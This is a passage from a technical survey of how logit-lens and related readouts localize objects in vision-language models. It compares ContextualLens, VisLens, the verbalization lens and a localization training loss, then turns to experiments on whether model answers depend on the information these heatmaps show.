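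The unembedding matrix has one fixed vector for each vocabulary token, so the lens compares a patch with "green" in general. Suppose a user asks about the colour of someone's hair, and the VLM answers "green" because the person's jacket is green. The heatmap for "green" is bright on the jacket, so a check that uses only the highest probability in the image would accept the answer. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example like this to motivate ContextualLens, which compares patches with the hidden vectors of the answer instead.

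The answer comes after the question, so its vectors can encode that "green" refers to hair. For an answer with k tokens, the method averages their vectors at a layer l_T and compares the average with each patch's vector at a layer l_I:

a = (1/k) Σ_i h_{l_T}(tᵢ)

score(j) = cos(a, h_{l_I}(pⱼ))

Averaging also combines an answer of several tokens, such as a street name, into one vector. To detect hallucinations, Phukan and colleagues take the highest patch score. A low maximum suggests that nothing in the picture supports the answer.

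They tested this on a benchmark that groups questions about pictures by the type of error they can produce. The table gives the mAP for detecting hallucinations with Qwen2-VL-7B. The third column uses the highest probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

| Type of question | Random guessing | Word decoding | Answer probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
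| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Printed text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

Word decoding is within two points of random guessing on attributes, comparisons and relations. ContextualLens adds 8 points on attributes and 13 on comparisons. It does worse than the answer probability on counting, because a patch of a car has little in common with the word "two". For one photograph of several people, the answers "3" and "2" scored 0.891 and 0.892.

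The advantage mostly disappeared on the other model they tested, InternLM-XComposer2. ContextualLens beat both alternatives by more than a point only on comparisons, and it scored below the answer probability on counting, environment and printed text. The method also needs labelled examples to choose the two layers, and Phukan and colleagues used 250 per question type. When they instead chose the layers for InternLM-XComposer2 using examples from the other question types, the scores barely changed except on printed text, which fell from 0.772 to 0.744.

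One version makes a heatmap by giving each patch its highest similarity over all layers. A second version returns a box. It averages the patch vectors inside every possible rectangle, of which a 24 by 24 grid has 90,000, and picks the rectangle whose average is most similar to the answer. Both versions were compared with word decoding on two question sets with marked evidence, one about text in pictures and one from people with visual impairments. The heatmaps had better precision-recall curves than word decoding on both sets and both models, and the boxes often had much higher precision but lower recall.

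Phukan and colleagues explain the low recall by the fact that a small patch of colour is enough to answer a question about an object's colour. The formula probably contributes too. If all the cat's patches had the same vector, a box around one of them would score the same as a box around the whole cat, so the formula would not favour the larger box.

The ContextualLens heatmap can change with the question even when the image comes first. For example, the answer "brown" highlights the doll or the pillow, depending on which one the question is about. The logit lens gives the same probabilities for any question that follows the image. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) confirmed this on one picture with two different questions.

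Cosine similarity doesn't always give a sharp map. In an example from *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, a cosine map was diffuse, while the logit lens at layer 28 located each object. The logit lens map summed the probabilities of several words per object, and the cosine map may not have compared the same vectors as ContextualLens. The answer's vector also takes in information from the image through attention, so some of its similarity to the jacket's patches may come from content the model copied from them. A high score therefore can't show that the patch supported the answer independently.

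### Translating early vectors with a tuned lens

He, Kim and Akata (2026), in *VisLens*, use word decoding to help VLMs find small objects in large photographs. Their method decodes the image tokens at the start of the language model, where the plain lens usually gives nonsense. It therefore needs a tuned lens, a small network that translates an early vector into the form the unembedding matrix was made for:

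g(h) = h + MLP(h)

p = softmax(W_U · norm(g(h)))

The MLP's output starts near zero, so at first the result is the same as the plain lens. Training then adjusts only the MLP, to bring p closer to q, the distribution that the plain lens gives for the same image token at the last layer. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_v q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

Suppose a patch's last-layer probabilities are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "fur", while at the early layer both are 0.1 and the rest goes to unrelated tokens. The divergence is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log 2, or about 1.80. If the translation raises "cat" to 0.6 and "fur" to 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.23.

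Training the tuned lens requires no labeled images, because the last layer supplies the targets. But the tuned lens also learns the last layer's mistakes. For a broom in one photograph, the last layer gives "gardening", "leaves", "branches", "handle" and "shovel". The tuned lens gives "branches", "trees", "leaves" and "shovel", so a search for "broom" finds nothing.

VisLens uses the decoded words in five steps:

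1. It takes the names of objects from the question, such as "baby carriage" and "cone", and leaves out words such as "colour" and "camera".
2. For each image token, it keeps the most probable words. The token's score for an object is the probability of its best matching word, or zero if none match.
3. It joins neighbouring tokens with scores above zero into clusters, including diagonal neighbours, and adds up the scores in each cluster.
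4. It draws a box around the strongest cluster and extends it to the next ones until the box would cover more than 20% of the image.
5. It cuts out the box and gives it to the model together with the original photograph.

In step 2, any word of a phrase can produce a match, so a patch that decodes to "fire" counts towards "fire hydrant", the same problem as with "hot dog". VisLens looks for synonyms, such as "bag" for "handbag", only when the phrase matches nowhere.

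He and colleagues trained a separate tuned lens for each of several layers and tested the lenses on small COCO objects. Token detection is the share of objects whose name, or a synonym, appears at some image token that overlaps the object. Crop inclusion is the share of objects that lie entirely inside the crop, and coverage is the average share of an object's box that lies inside the crop.

| Where the lens reads | Token detection | Crop inclusion | Coverage |
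|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1, tuned lens | 0.567 | 0.390 | 0.641 |
| After layer 8, tuned lens | 0.562 | 0.387 | 0.636 |
| After layer 22, tuned lens | 0.570 | 0.386 | 0.632 |
| Last layer, plain lens | 0.582 | 0.393 | 0.653 |

This partly answers the earlier question of whether the language model's layers add localization to what CLIP supplies. Token detection is only 1.5 points higher after all the layers than it is for the projected vectors that enter the first one. The tuned lens works on each image token separately, so it can't collect evidence from neighbouring patches. Whatever it finds before layer 1 must already have been in that token when it entered the language model.

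But the test is lenient, since one matching token on the object is enough and matching tokens elsewhere aren't penalized. It covers only small objects, and He and colleagues don't say which VLM they used for it. The comparison also leaves out the plain lens at the early layers, so it doesn't show how much the translation improved the reading. Even at the last layer, about four in ten small objects had no token that decoded to their name.

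The crops raised accuracy on V*Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, from 73.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 64.9% to 74.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 71.7% to 81.7% for InternVL3-8B. On three benchmarks of ordinary questions, accuracy changed by at most one point. When He and colleagues made the crops with SAM 3 instead, a segmentation model that accepts a text prompt, V*Bench accuracy was 74.3%, 71.2% and 77.0% for the same three models. SAM 3 often found nothing to crop, while VisLens made a crop for more than 90% of the questions.

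Of the four limits on the box that He and colleagues tried with Qwen2.5-VL, 20% gave the best V*Bench accuracy, 74.3%, compared with 68.6% for a 10% limit. If they chose the limit using these scores, some of the gain on V*Bench comes from tuning on the test set. Accuracy is also a poor measure of outlines, because a crop can help even when it contains mostly background. They add that the method does poorly on charts and diagrams, where a single patch may hold only a digit or part of an arrow.

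### Borrowing the heads that read printed text

Feucht and colleagues build their readout, the verbalization lens, from the model's weights. To find the attention heads that VLMs use to read, they first put random English words on ImageNet photographs and asked the model to transcribe them. At the position where the model was about to write the word, they applied the logit lens to each head's output and recorded the probability of the printed word, averaged over 1,024 images.

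The researchers selected the top 10% of heads, which is 115 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages left the model unable to transcribe the words. Replacing the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

The selected heads turned out to describe more than text. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers". Redirecting attention this way takes a separate run of the model for every image token, so they approximate it with one matrix. A head that attends fully to a token multiplies the token's vector by two trained matrices, W_V and then W_O. Adding up these products over the selected heads gives

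L = Σ_(l,h) W_O(l,h) · W_V(l,h)

p = softmax(W_U · norm(L · h))

where h in the second line is the image token's vector at any layer. Suppose the vector at a patch of cat has a strong component, say 3, in a direction that these heads turn into "cat", and a weak one, 0.2, in the direction that W_U itself reads as "cat". The plain lens uses only the 0.2. The matrix L moves the strong component to where W_U can read it.

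The lens needs no further training and uses masks only to choose the threshold. The table compares it with the plain lens and with a matrix built the same way from random heads.

| Model and measure | Plain logit lens | Random heads | Verbalization lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mIoU | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mAP | 0.374 | 0.302 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mIoU | 0.223 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
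| Qwen3-VL-2B, mAP | 0.462 | 0.224 | 0.463 |

The choice of heads matters, since the verbalization lens beats the random heads by 10 points of mAP on the larger model and 24 on the smaller one. It improves only modestly on the plain lens, gaining about 3 points of mIoU on both models and 3 points of mAP on one, while mAP hardly changes on Qwen3-VL-2B. On that model, the random heads' mIoU is 0.157, exactly what marking every token would give. They probably did mark nearly every token, because their threshold was a probability of 0.00000005.

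The lens is much better at showing whether an object is in the picture than where it is. In the test on photographs with and without each COCO category, it separated the two groups almost perfectly at every layer, including the first. The image tokens therefore contain information about which objects are present, and the low mIoU must come from which tokens contain it, how strongly they respond, or both. Tokens that behave like registers are one possible cause. Another is taking the maximum over all layers, which may raise more background scores with a lens that gives readable words at every layer.

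The test's vocabulary may also lower the scores. Qwen's image tokens often decode to Chinese words, but the heatmaps use the English names of the COCO categories. In one example, the English "phone" marks both a mobile phone and a landline, while Chinese has a separate word that marks each. Adding the probabilities of an object's English and Chinese names might therefore improve the masks, though Feucht and colleagues didn't try this.

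Feucht and colleagues also compared their verbalization lens with LatentLens, which matches image tokens to a collection of text vectors. GPT-5 looked at one patch per image and judged whether any of the top five words fitted. The verbalization lens scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged over six layers, and about the same on the other three models. But the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture, so a patch of sky that decodes to "cat" counts as a success if there is a cat on the ground. The scores therefore don't measure localization. Feucht and colleagues have also used the matrix in reverse, to edit which objects a model describes.

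### Training image tokens to decode to the right word

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Preserving Localized Patch Semantics in VLMs*, change the model instead of the readout. (This appears to be another version of the paper mentioned earlier for its rule about bounding boxes.) They add a term to the training loss, the Logit Lens Loss, that rewards image tokens for decoding to the name of the object they show. Let B be the image tokens that overlap an object's bounding box, O all the other image tokens, and p_s(v) the probability that the logit lens gives word v at token s in the last layer. The loss is

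LLL = −(1/|B|) Σ_{s∈B} log p_s(v) − (1/|O|) Σ_{s∈O} log(1 − p_s(v))

The first term raises the word's probability inside the box, and the second lowers it outside. For example, an image might have only five tokens, with "cat" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 for the two inside the box and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.4 for the three outside. The first term is (2.30 + 0.69)/2 = 1.50 and the second is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.51)/3 = 0.18, for a total of 1.68. For a name with several vocabulary tokens, the loss is averaged over them. The full training loss is the usual next-word prediction loss plus half of LLL.

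The gradient shows how the loss changes an image token. For a token s inside the box with last-layer vector h_s, it is

∂LLL/∂h_s ∝ Σ_j p_s(j) · U_j − U_v

where U_j is the vector for vocabulary token j in the unembedding matrix. Suppose the patch currently gives "cat" 0.1, "fur" 0.6 and "wall" 0.3. A training step then moves its vector along 0.9 U_cat − 0.6 U_fur − 0.3 U_wall, towards "cat" and away from the other two.

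The first term of the loss reaches its minimum only when "cat" has all the probability, which leaves none for "kitten" or "fur". The formula therefore doesn't support Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's emphasis that the loss does not suppress related words. Training stops well before that minimum, but it still pushes the map towards one word per object. The loss also trains sofa patches in the corners of the box around the cat to decode to "cat".

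The usual loss can't do this because it applies only to the words of the answer. It gives no gradient to the image tokens' vectors in the last layer, since no later layer uses them. In earlier layers, the gradient reaches an image token only through text tokens' attention to it, which is often weak.

This may also explain the poor maps better than Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's account, in which localized information diffuses from the image tokens to the text tokens as the two mix. In their set-up the image comes first, so causal masking stops the text from changing the image tokens. The text tokens can copy information from an image token without removing it. It's more likely that training doesn't push the last layers to keep an image token close to the word for its patch.

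They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. The image encoder and the unembedding matrix stayed frozen. On RefCOCO, they asked the models to write the bounding box of the object a phrase describes. The table gives the cIoU, in percent, of Qwen2.5-VL's heatmaps after thresholding. In the last row, SAM turned a box drawn around the heatmap into a mask.

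| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.2 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning with LLL | 71.2 | 63.1 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuning with LLL, then SAM | 80.1 | 72.6 | 74.3 |

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that LLaVA-1.5 scores 59.4% on RefCOCO in its original form, 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.8% with the new loss, LLL. For both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data adds about 2 points and LLL adds another 6 or 7. On the other two datasets, LLL adds 9 to 11 points to Qwen's score.

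The boxes that the models write as text improved much less than the heatmaps. Qwen2.5-VL's written box had an IoU of at least 0.5 for 90.05% of the RefCOCO phrases before training, 90.60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91.50% with LLL.

The gains were larger on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a cat in the image?". Half of the questions are about objects that aren't there, so accuracy is a rough measure of how often a model hallucinates objects. Training for this test used about 160,000 question-answer pairs built from COCO images. Accuracies are in percent.

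| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With LLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained for POPE | 86.23 | 90.03 | 92.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for POPE | 86.77 | 90.50 | 93.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on RefCOCO | 86.77 | 86.30 | 87.90 |

Qwen's 3.4-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning amounts to about 100 of the 3,000 questions, and part of it depends on the settings. Accuracy was 93.87% with the loss applied to the last layer, 91.37% with layers 13 to 16, and 90.86% with the top four layers, which is hardly better than leaving the loss out. All four weights tried for the loss beat ordinary fine-tuning, by 1.9 to 3.4 points, so the improvement seems real, but the settings were compared using the same POPE accuracy that is reported as the result.

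The last row is the fairer test of whether the loss makes the model more reliable in general, because neither version had trained on POPE questions. The loss had a small effect here. Ordinary fine-tuning on RefCOCO slightly lowered the accuracy, and adding the loss raised it to 1.1 points above the original model.

The models trained on RefCOCO were also tested on pointing, by writing the coordinates of an object's centre for 1,500 pictures from another dataset, PixMo-Points. LLaVA-1.5's median error fell from 13.60 pixels to 12.95 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 9.21 with LLL. Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 7.07 pixels to 6.95 with fine-tuning and to 6.30 with LLL, while GPT-4o's was 7.07. The LLaVA result is the stronger evidence for the loss, which reduced the error several times as much as fine-tuning alone.

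### Conflicting results for the plain lens on Qwen

To motivate their method, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write that the logit lens doesn't work well on VLMs newer than LLaVA, and they show sparse, confusing heatmaps from the original Qwen2.5-VL. But in their own results, that model reaches 63.2% on RefCOCO, higher than LLaVA-1.5's 59.4%. It is only 11 points below the 74.1% they list for LISA-7B, a VLM trained to produce masks. Its score is also about four times the 16.1% that Feucht and colleagues measured on Qwen3-VL-8B.

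Differences in the tests could account for part of the gap. Feucht and colleagues used a later Qwen model and gave every object the same weight, while cIoU gives large objects more weight. They also used one threshold for all images. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki set the threshold for each image from the heatmap's own values, which suits a model whose probabilities vary a lot between images. In their supplement, they report that the mean worked better as a threshold than one standard deviation above or below it.

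The supplement describes this as the general rule and doesn't separately describe the original model's masks. It doesn't specify whether these heatmaps came from the last layer or from the maximum over all layers, as in Jiang and colleagues' method. It also doesn't explain how a phrase such as "the cat on the left" became a heatmap. A heatmap for "cat" marks every cat in the picture, but each RefCOCO phrase refers to only one object, so 63.2% is surprisingly high for maps that look sparse and confusing.

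Other research suggests that the plain lens works on Qwen2.5-VL to some extent. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports meaningful words at the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B, most clearly at layer 25, and of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most clearly at a later layer. In the comparison by Veikherman and colleagues described earlier, ranks also located objects on Qwen2.5-VL much better than probabilities, which Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use for their heatmaps.

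The most likely explanation is that Qwen's image tokens contain the right words, but the probability of a single word is a poor way to read them. The improvement from LLL is easier to trust than the absolute scores, as long as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki made the masks the same way for every version. I would not use the 63.2% as a baseline for other methods until someone reproduces it.

### Heatmaps from a model trained on boxes

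A sharp heatmap from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL is weak evidence that the original model encoded where objects are. The loss trains image patches inside human-drawn boxes around cats to decode to "cat", so a good heatmap for "cat" afterwards mainly shows that the training worked. The same training might produce a good heatmap in a model that did not encode the cat's location before.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say they want to preserve the information the model already has about each part of the image, not teach it new concepts. Their experiments can't show which of these the training does, because they score the heatmaps on the same COCO categories they trained on. One test would be to train with boxes for 60 of the 80 COCO categories and score the heatmaps for the other 20. If the heatmaps for those 20 improved just as much, the training would probably have made existing information easier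 to read. The PixMo-Points test does include new categories, but it scores written coordinates instead of heatmaps.

The choice of layer makes it even harder to connect the heatmap with the model's answers, because the loss applies to the image tokens in the last layer, and the model doesn't use those vectors to produce its answer. But the gradient also changes earlier layers, which may be why accuracy on POPE improved. In the fine-tuned model, the last token of the answer paid more attention on average to the object's box than to the rest of the image, which wasn't true of the original model or after ordinary fine-tuning. These findings are about the fine-tuned model, so a user who wants to know why the original Qwen2.5-VL wrote "cat" still has to examine the original.

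The frozen readouts are better evidence about the original model, though some are better than others. The verbalization lens uses only weights the model already had, and its comparison with random heads shows how much an arbitrary matrix would find. VisLens trains its tuned lens on the model's own last layer, so the lens has no boxes to learn locations from. But for an 8-billion-parameter VLM, the lens has about four million trainable parameters, enough to learn some associations between image vectors and words that the VLM's early layers don't make themselves. Training the same lens on a VLM whose image encoder has random weights would show how much of the heatmap comes from the lens.

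## Whether the model uses the information a heatmap shows

A heatmap from an unmodified model can show that the image tokens on a cat decode to "cat". It doesn't show that the model answered "cat" because of those tokens. Someone looking at a sharp heatmap might believe any of these claims:

1. The image tokens on the cat contain information about the cat.
2. The unembedding matrix, or another fixed readout, turns that information into the word "cat".
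3. The model's answer depends on that information, so the answer would change if the information did.
4. The answer depends on it in the right way. For example, the model says "cat" because of the animal and not because of the scratching post, and it describes the left cat when the user asks about the left cat.

The overlap between a heatmap and a human-drawn mask is evidence only for claims 1 and 2, because it depends on the image tokens and the mask but not on how the model reached its answer.

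A word can be readable at a token even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that token. For a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers, possibly a count of the apples, at background tokens. When they replaced these tokens, the model's description stayed the same, and the logit lens still showed the numbers. They suggest that the language model may produce such words itself instead of reading them from the image.

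Researchers test whether an answer depends on certain tokens by changing those tokens and asking the model the same question again. Almost any large change can disturb a model, so the result means little without a control, such as making the same change to randomly chosen tokens.

### Removing the object's image tokens

Neo and colleagues took COCO photographs with one small object of a given kind, covering about 2 to 4% of the picture. They kept the 4,318 in which the model named the object correctly but failed to name it once they covered it with noise. They then replaced the image tokens at the object's location in the original photographs with an average image token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They did this after the projection, so the encoder had processed the whole picture but the language model received the altered tokens.

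They tested the model in three ways. They asked for a description and checked whether it still mentioned the object, asked "Is there a cat in this image?", and asked 100 handwritten questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong. (The caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the column headings and the controls fit only this reading.)

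| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings of tokens | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Highest gradient attribution | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

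Gradient attribution is a demanding control because it estimates how much each token affects the answer "Yes". Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours harmed LLaVA's answers more than replacing 40 tokens chosen by gradient attribution, and far more than replacing 40 random tokens. LLaVA's answers therefore depend on information near the object.

The abstract's figure of "over 70%" applies only when the neighbouring tokens are replaced along with the object's own. When only the object's own tokens were replaced, LLaVA still answered the yes-or-no question correctly in about 85% of cases, although it had failed on all of these pictures when noise covered the object. The neighbouring tokens must therefore hold enough information about the object to support an answer, presumably because the encoder had already mixed it into them. A heatmap that marked the object and all the neighbours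 would have an IoU of only about 38% (12.6 / 33.4), even though LLaVA can use all of those tokens to answer.

The choice of photographs also limits the result. If a model writes "microwave" because the picture shows a kitchen, it will probably still write it after noise covers the microwave, so the filter removes that picture. The experiment shows where the information is when the model needs to see the object, but it can't measure how often that happens.

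Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5 in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (2026). Their filter used copies of the photographs with the object painted out and the background filled in. They asked the models to list the objects in the picture and, separately, to write a bounding box for a named object. The table gives success rates in percent, which for boxes are averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

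| Model | Task | No change | Object tokens replaced | Random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Name | 58.1 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Box | 35.3 | 5.9 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Name | 65.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Box | 47.0 | 7.4 | 45.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Name | 83.3 | 33.2 | 83.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Box | 72.6 | 11.3 | 70.5 |

For LLaVA, the object covered 8% of the image tokens on average, and the control replaced the same share. For InternVL, the control replaced slightly more tokens than the object covered. Replacing only the object's tokens did more damage here than in the earlier test, probably because the objects were larger and the neighbouring tokens held less of the information.

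When they replaced only the interior of the object and left a one-token-wide ring around its edge, LLaVA-7B's success rate fell by just 2.8 points for names and 3.6 for boxes. The information is therefore redundant, and the model can do without many of the patches on a cat that may be bright in a heatmap. Replacing the tokens whose vectors are unusually long had almost no effect in either study. Luo and colleagues had found that these tokens often carry the object's class in LLaVA, so the information is present in them but, at least for these tasks, unnecessary.

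InternVL processes each picture both as a small overview and as enlarged tiles. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview lowered the box score by 36.4 points, and replacing them in the tiles lowered it by 9.7. A heatmap made from only one view leaves out some of the information the model uses.

### Naming an object and placing it

A mask score measures whether the right tokens are in the right places. To test whether the places matter for the answer, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled either all the image tokens or only those on the object before the language model received them.

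| Model | Task | No shuffling | Within the object | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Name | 58.1 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Box | 35.3 | 35.3 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Name | 65.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Box | 47.0 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Name | 83.3 | 83.2 | 81.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Box | 72.6 | 37.7 | 4.7 |

Shuffling the whole image ruined the boxes but hardly changed the names, and the LLaVA models even named slightly more objects. A heatmap for "cat" would then presumably be bright at scattered positions, and its IoU with the mask would fall sharply, yet the model would name the cat about as often as before. An accurate outline is therefore weak evidence of how a VLM arrives at the word "cat". The model seems to need cat tokens somewhere in the sequence, but not in any particular arrangement.

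The box does depend on the position of the object tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied random tokens from the object into the area around it, the predicted boxes grew to match. They conclude that the model treats an object as a container, meaning that the box depends on which region holds object tokens and little on their order inside it. The LLaVA results support this. But shuffling tokens within the object cut InternVL's box score by almost half, so the researchers' description of the loss as slight does not fit that model.

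They also looked for the attention heads that do each task, using 50 pairs of pictures with and without the object. They ran the model on the picture without the object but gave one head the output it had produced for the picture with it. They then measured how far this moved the model towards the correct answer:

MF = (P_without − P_patched) / (P_without − P_with)

P is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. If perplexity is 5.0 without the object, 2.0 with it and 4.4 with one head patched, the mediation fraction (MF) is 0.2, so this head accounts for a fifth of the drop from 5.0 to 2.0.

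Only a few heads had large values, mostly in layers 11 to 16 for LLaVA and 16 to 22 for InternVL. The ten most important heads for naming and the ten for boxes had two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. In LLaVA-7B, the top 50 for each task had 20 in common. Two random sets of 50 from 1,024 heads would share only two or three, so the tasks use largely separate heads but overlap much more than chance would produce. Switching off the naming heads also made the boxes much worse. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies the object and then locates it.

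LLaVA's object words were most readable around layer 25, well after these heads. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also blocked all later tokens from attending to the object's tokens, a few layers at a time. In LLaVA, this was most harmful in the early and middle layers, and blocking the later layers changed little. The model seems to use the information in the image tokens before the words become clearest there, so a heatmap from layer 25 may show what those tokens turned into after the model had already used them.

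Neo and colleagues found a later peak when they blocked only the last token of the prompt from attending to the object and its neighbours. LLaVA kept 82% of its performance on the open questions when they blocked this attention in layers 15 to 24, and 89% when they blocked it in layers 21 to 31. The two results may be compatible if information about the object first moves to the words of the question, and then to the last token from both those words and the image. This would also explain why LLaVA kept 67% of its performance even when they blocked the last token's attention to the object in every layer.

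### Erasing a word from the image tokens

Replacing a token removes everything in it, including information that no heatmap shows. Jiang and colleagues made a narrower change that targets the word itself. To erase "cat", they took the language model's hidden vector t for the word and changed every image token k at one layer, provided that its dot product with t was positive:

k → k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t

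With α = 1, the edit removes exactly the part of k that points along t. The LLaVA experiments used α = 3.5, which reverses that part. If k has a component of 2 along t, the edit changes it to −5, so the edited token points away from "cat".

They applied this to real and hallucinated objects that the models had mentioned in descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs. The table gives the percentage of these objects that disappeared from the new descriptions.

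| Model | Objects erased | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Hallucinated | 86.0 | 72.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Real | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Hallucinated | 83.3 | 74.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Real | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The model's mention of a bowl that isn't in the picture therefore depends on something close to the word "bowl" in the image tokens. This information is readable and the answer depends on it, but it is wrong, so an answer can meet claims 2 and 3 and still fail claim 4.

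The result for real objects is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the image tokens represent hallucinated objects more weakly, which makes them easier to remove. The model might also still mention a real cat because of its fur, whiskers and shape, or because text tokens received information about the cat before the edited layer. In LLaVA, they edited layer 19, after the layers with the naming heads. Editing a late layer can't be the whole explanation, because in InstructBLIP they edited layer 1 and 84% of the real objects remained in the descriptions.

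The choice of settings may also explain some of the gap between 86.0% and 6.9%. Jiang and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and strengths on 500 photographs while erasing hallucinated objects, and rejected any that also reduced the number of real objects in the descriptions. At high strengths, both kinds of object disappeared and the text became nonsensical. The chosen settings therefore favoured edits that leave real objects alone. But they didn't choose settings based directly on what happens when real objects are the target, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

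The published comparison has no control that erases an unrelated word at the same strength. Erasing the real objects serves as a partial control, because it left the descriptions largely intact. The counts of hallucinated objects are less favourable than the removal rates. LLaVA's descriptions contained 4,372 hallucinated objects before the edit and 3,348 after the edit targeted all of them at once. If 72.8% of the original ones disappeared, about 1,190 remained and roughly 2,160 of the 3,348 were new, so the model often replaced one invented object with another.

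This edit changes every image token, so it can't show that the description depends on the tokens a heatmap marks. A direct test would erase "cat" only at the marked tokens and compare the effect with erasing it at the same number of unmarked tokens.

### Swapping one object for another

The verbalization lens, which Feucht and colleagues built from the heads that read printed text, also works in reverse. Starting from the unembedding vector u of a word, they compute a vector v in the space of the image tokens that the lens would turn into that word:

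v = L⁺ · u

L⁺ is an approximate inverse of the lens's matrix L. It keeps only the strongest directions of L, which hold 60% of its total energy (the sum of its squared singular values), because the weak ones would otherwise dominate the inverse. To replace an ant with an iPod in image token a, they calculate

λ = (a · v_ant) / ‖v_ant‖²

a → a − λ · v_ant + α · λ · v_iPod

If λ is 2 and α is 4, the edit subtracts 2 units of "ant" and adds 8 units of "iPod". They apply it to all image tokens in all layers, but a token without any "ant" has a λ near zero and barely changes. The edit should therefore act mostly where the lens detects the ant, though they did not measure this separately.

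After the edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described the ant as "an iPod, resting on a green plant stem" with a reddish-brown finish. The description kept the ant's colour and surroundings but changed its identity. In another example, Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver and explained the remaining wheels and licence plate by calling the picture surreal.

To test this on more pictures, they edited 256 random ImageNet images, swapping each object for a randomly chosen ImageNet class. OpenAI's o4-mini scored the new descriptions from 0 to 10 for how prominent the old and new objects were, how much else had changed, and how well the text read. Swapping with these vectors worked better than swapping with the raw unembedding vectors. The paper shows the scores only as curves and gives no success rate, so it's hard to say how often swaps are as clean as the ant example.

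The experiment is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the directions the lens reads, but weaker evidence that they normally depend on them as much as the edit suggests. The swaps worked only when α was above 1, and Feucht and colleagues think the extra strength may be needed to override information about the old object that their vectors miss. Subtracting "ant" without adding anything would show how much the original description relied on that component, but all the strengths they tried add the new object at least as strongly as the old one.

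In another test, closer to normal use, they switched off the text-reading heads of Qwen3-VL-2B while it answered general questions about pictures. Accuracy stayed the same on yes-or-no and counting questions. On other questions, such as what type of food a picture shows, it fell slightly more than when they switched off the same number of random heads. So the model can apparently answer a question like "Is there a cat?" without the heads that make "cat" readable.

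*Gaze Heads* (2026) instead changes the model's attention. It identifies a small set of attention heads that follow the region the model is describing. Redirecting their attention makes the model describe another region, without retraining. An attention map from these heads would be a better guide to which region a description depends on than an average over all heads. In Qwen3-VL-2B, three of the ten gaze heads are also among the text-reading heads that Feucht and colleagues use, compared with one expected by chance.

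### Information that the answer ignores

If a model uses the information at its image tokens, it should usually answer correctly when that information is there. Veikherman and colleagues tested how often this fails. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, such as the colour of a traffic light. For each wrong answer, they used one small classifier to test the image tokens for evidence of the object, and another to test for evidence of its correct attribute inside the human-drawn box.

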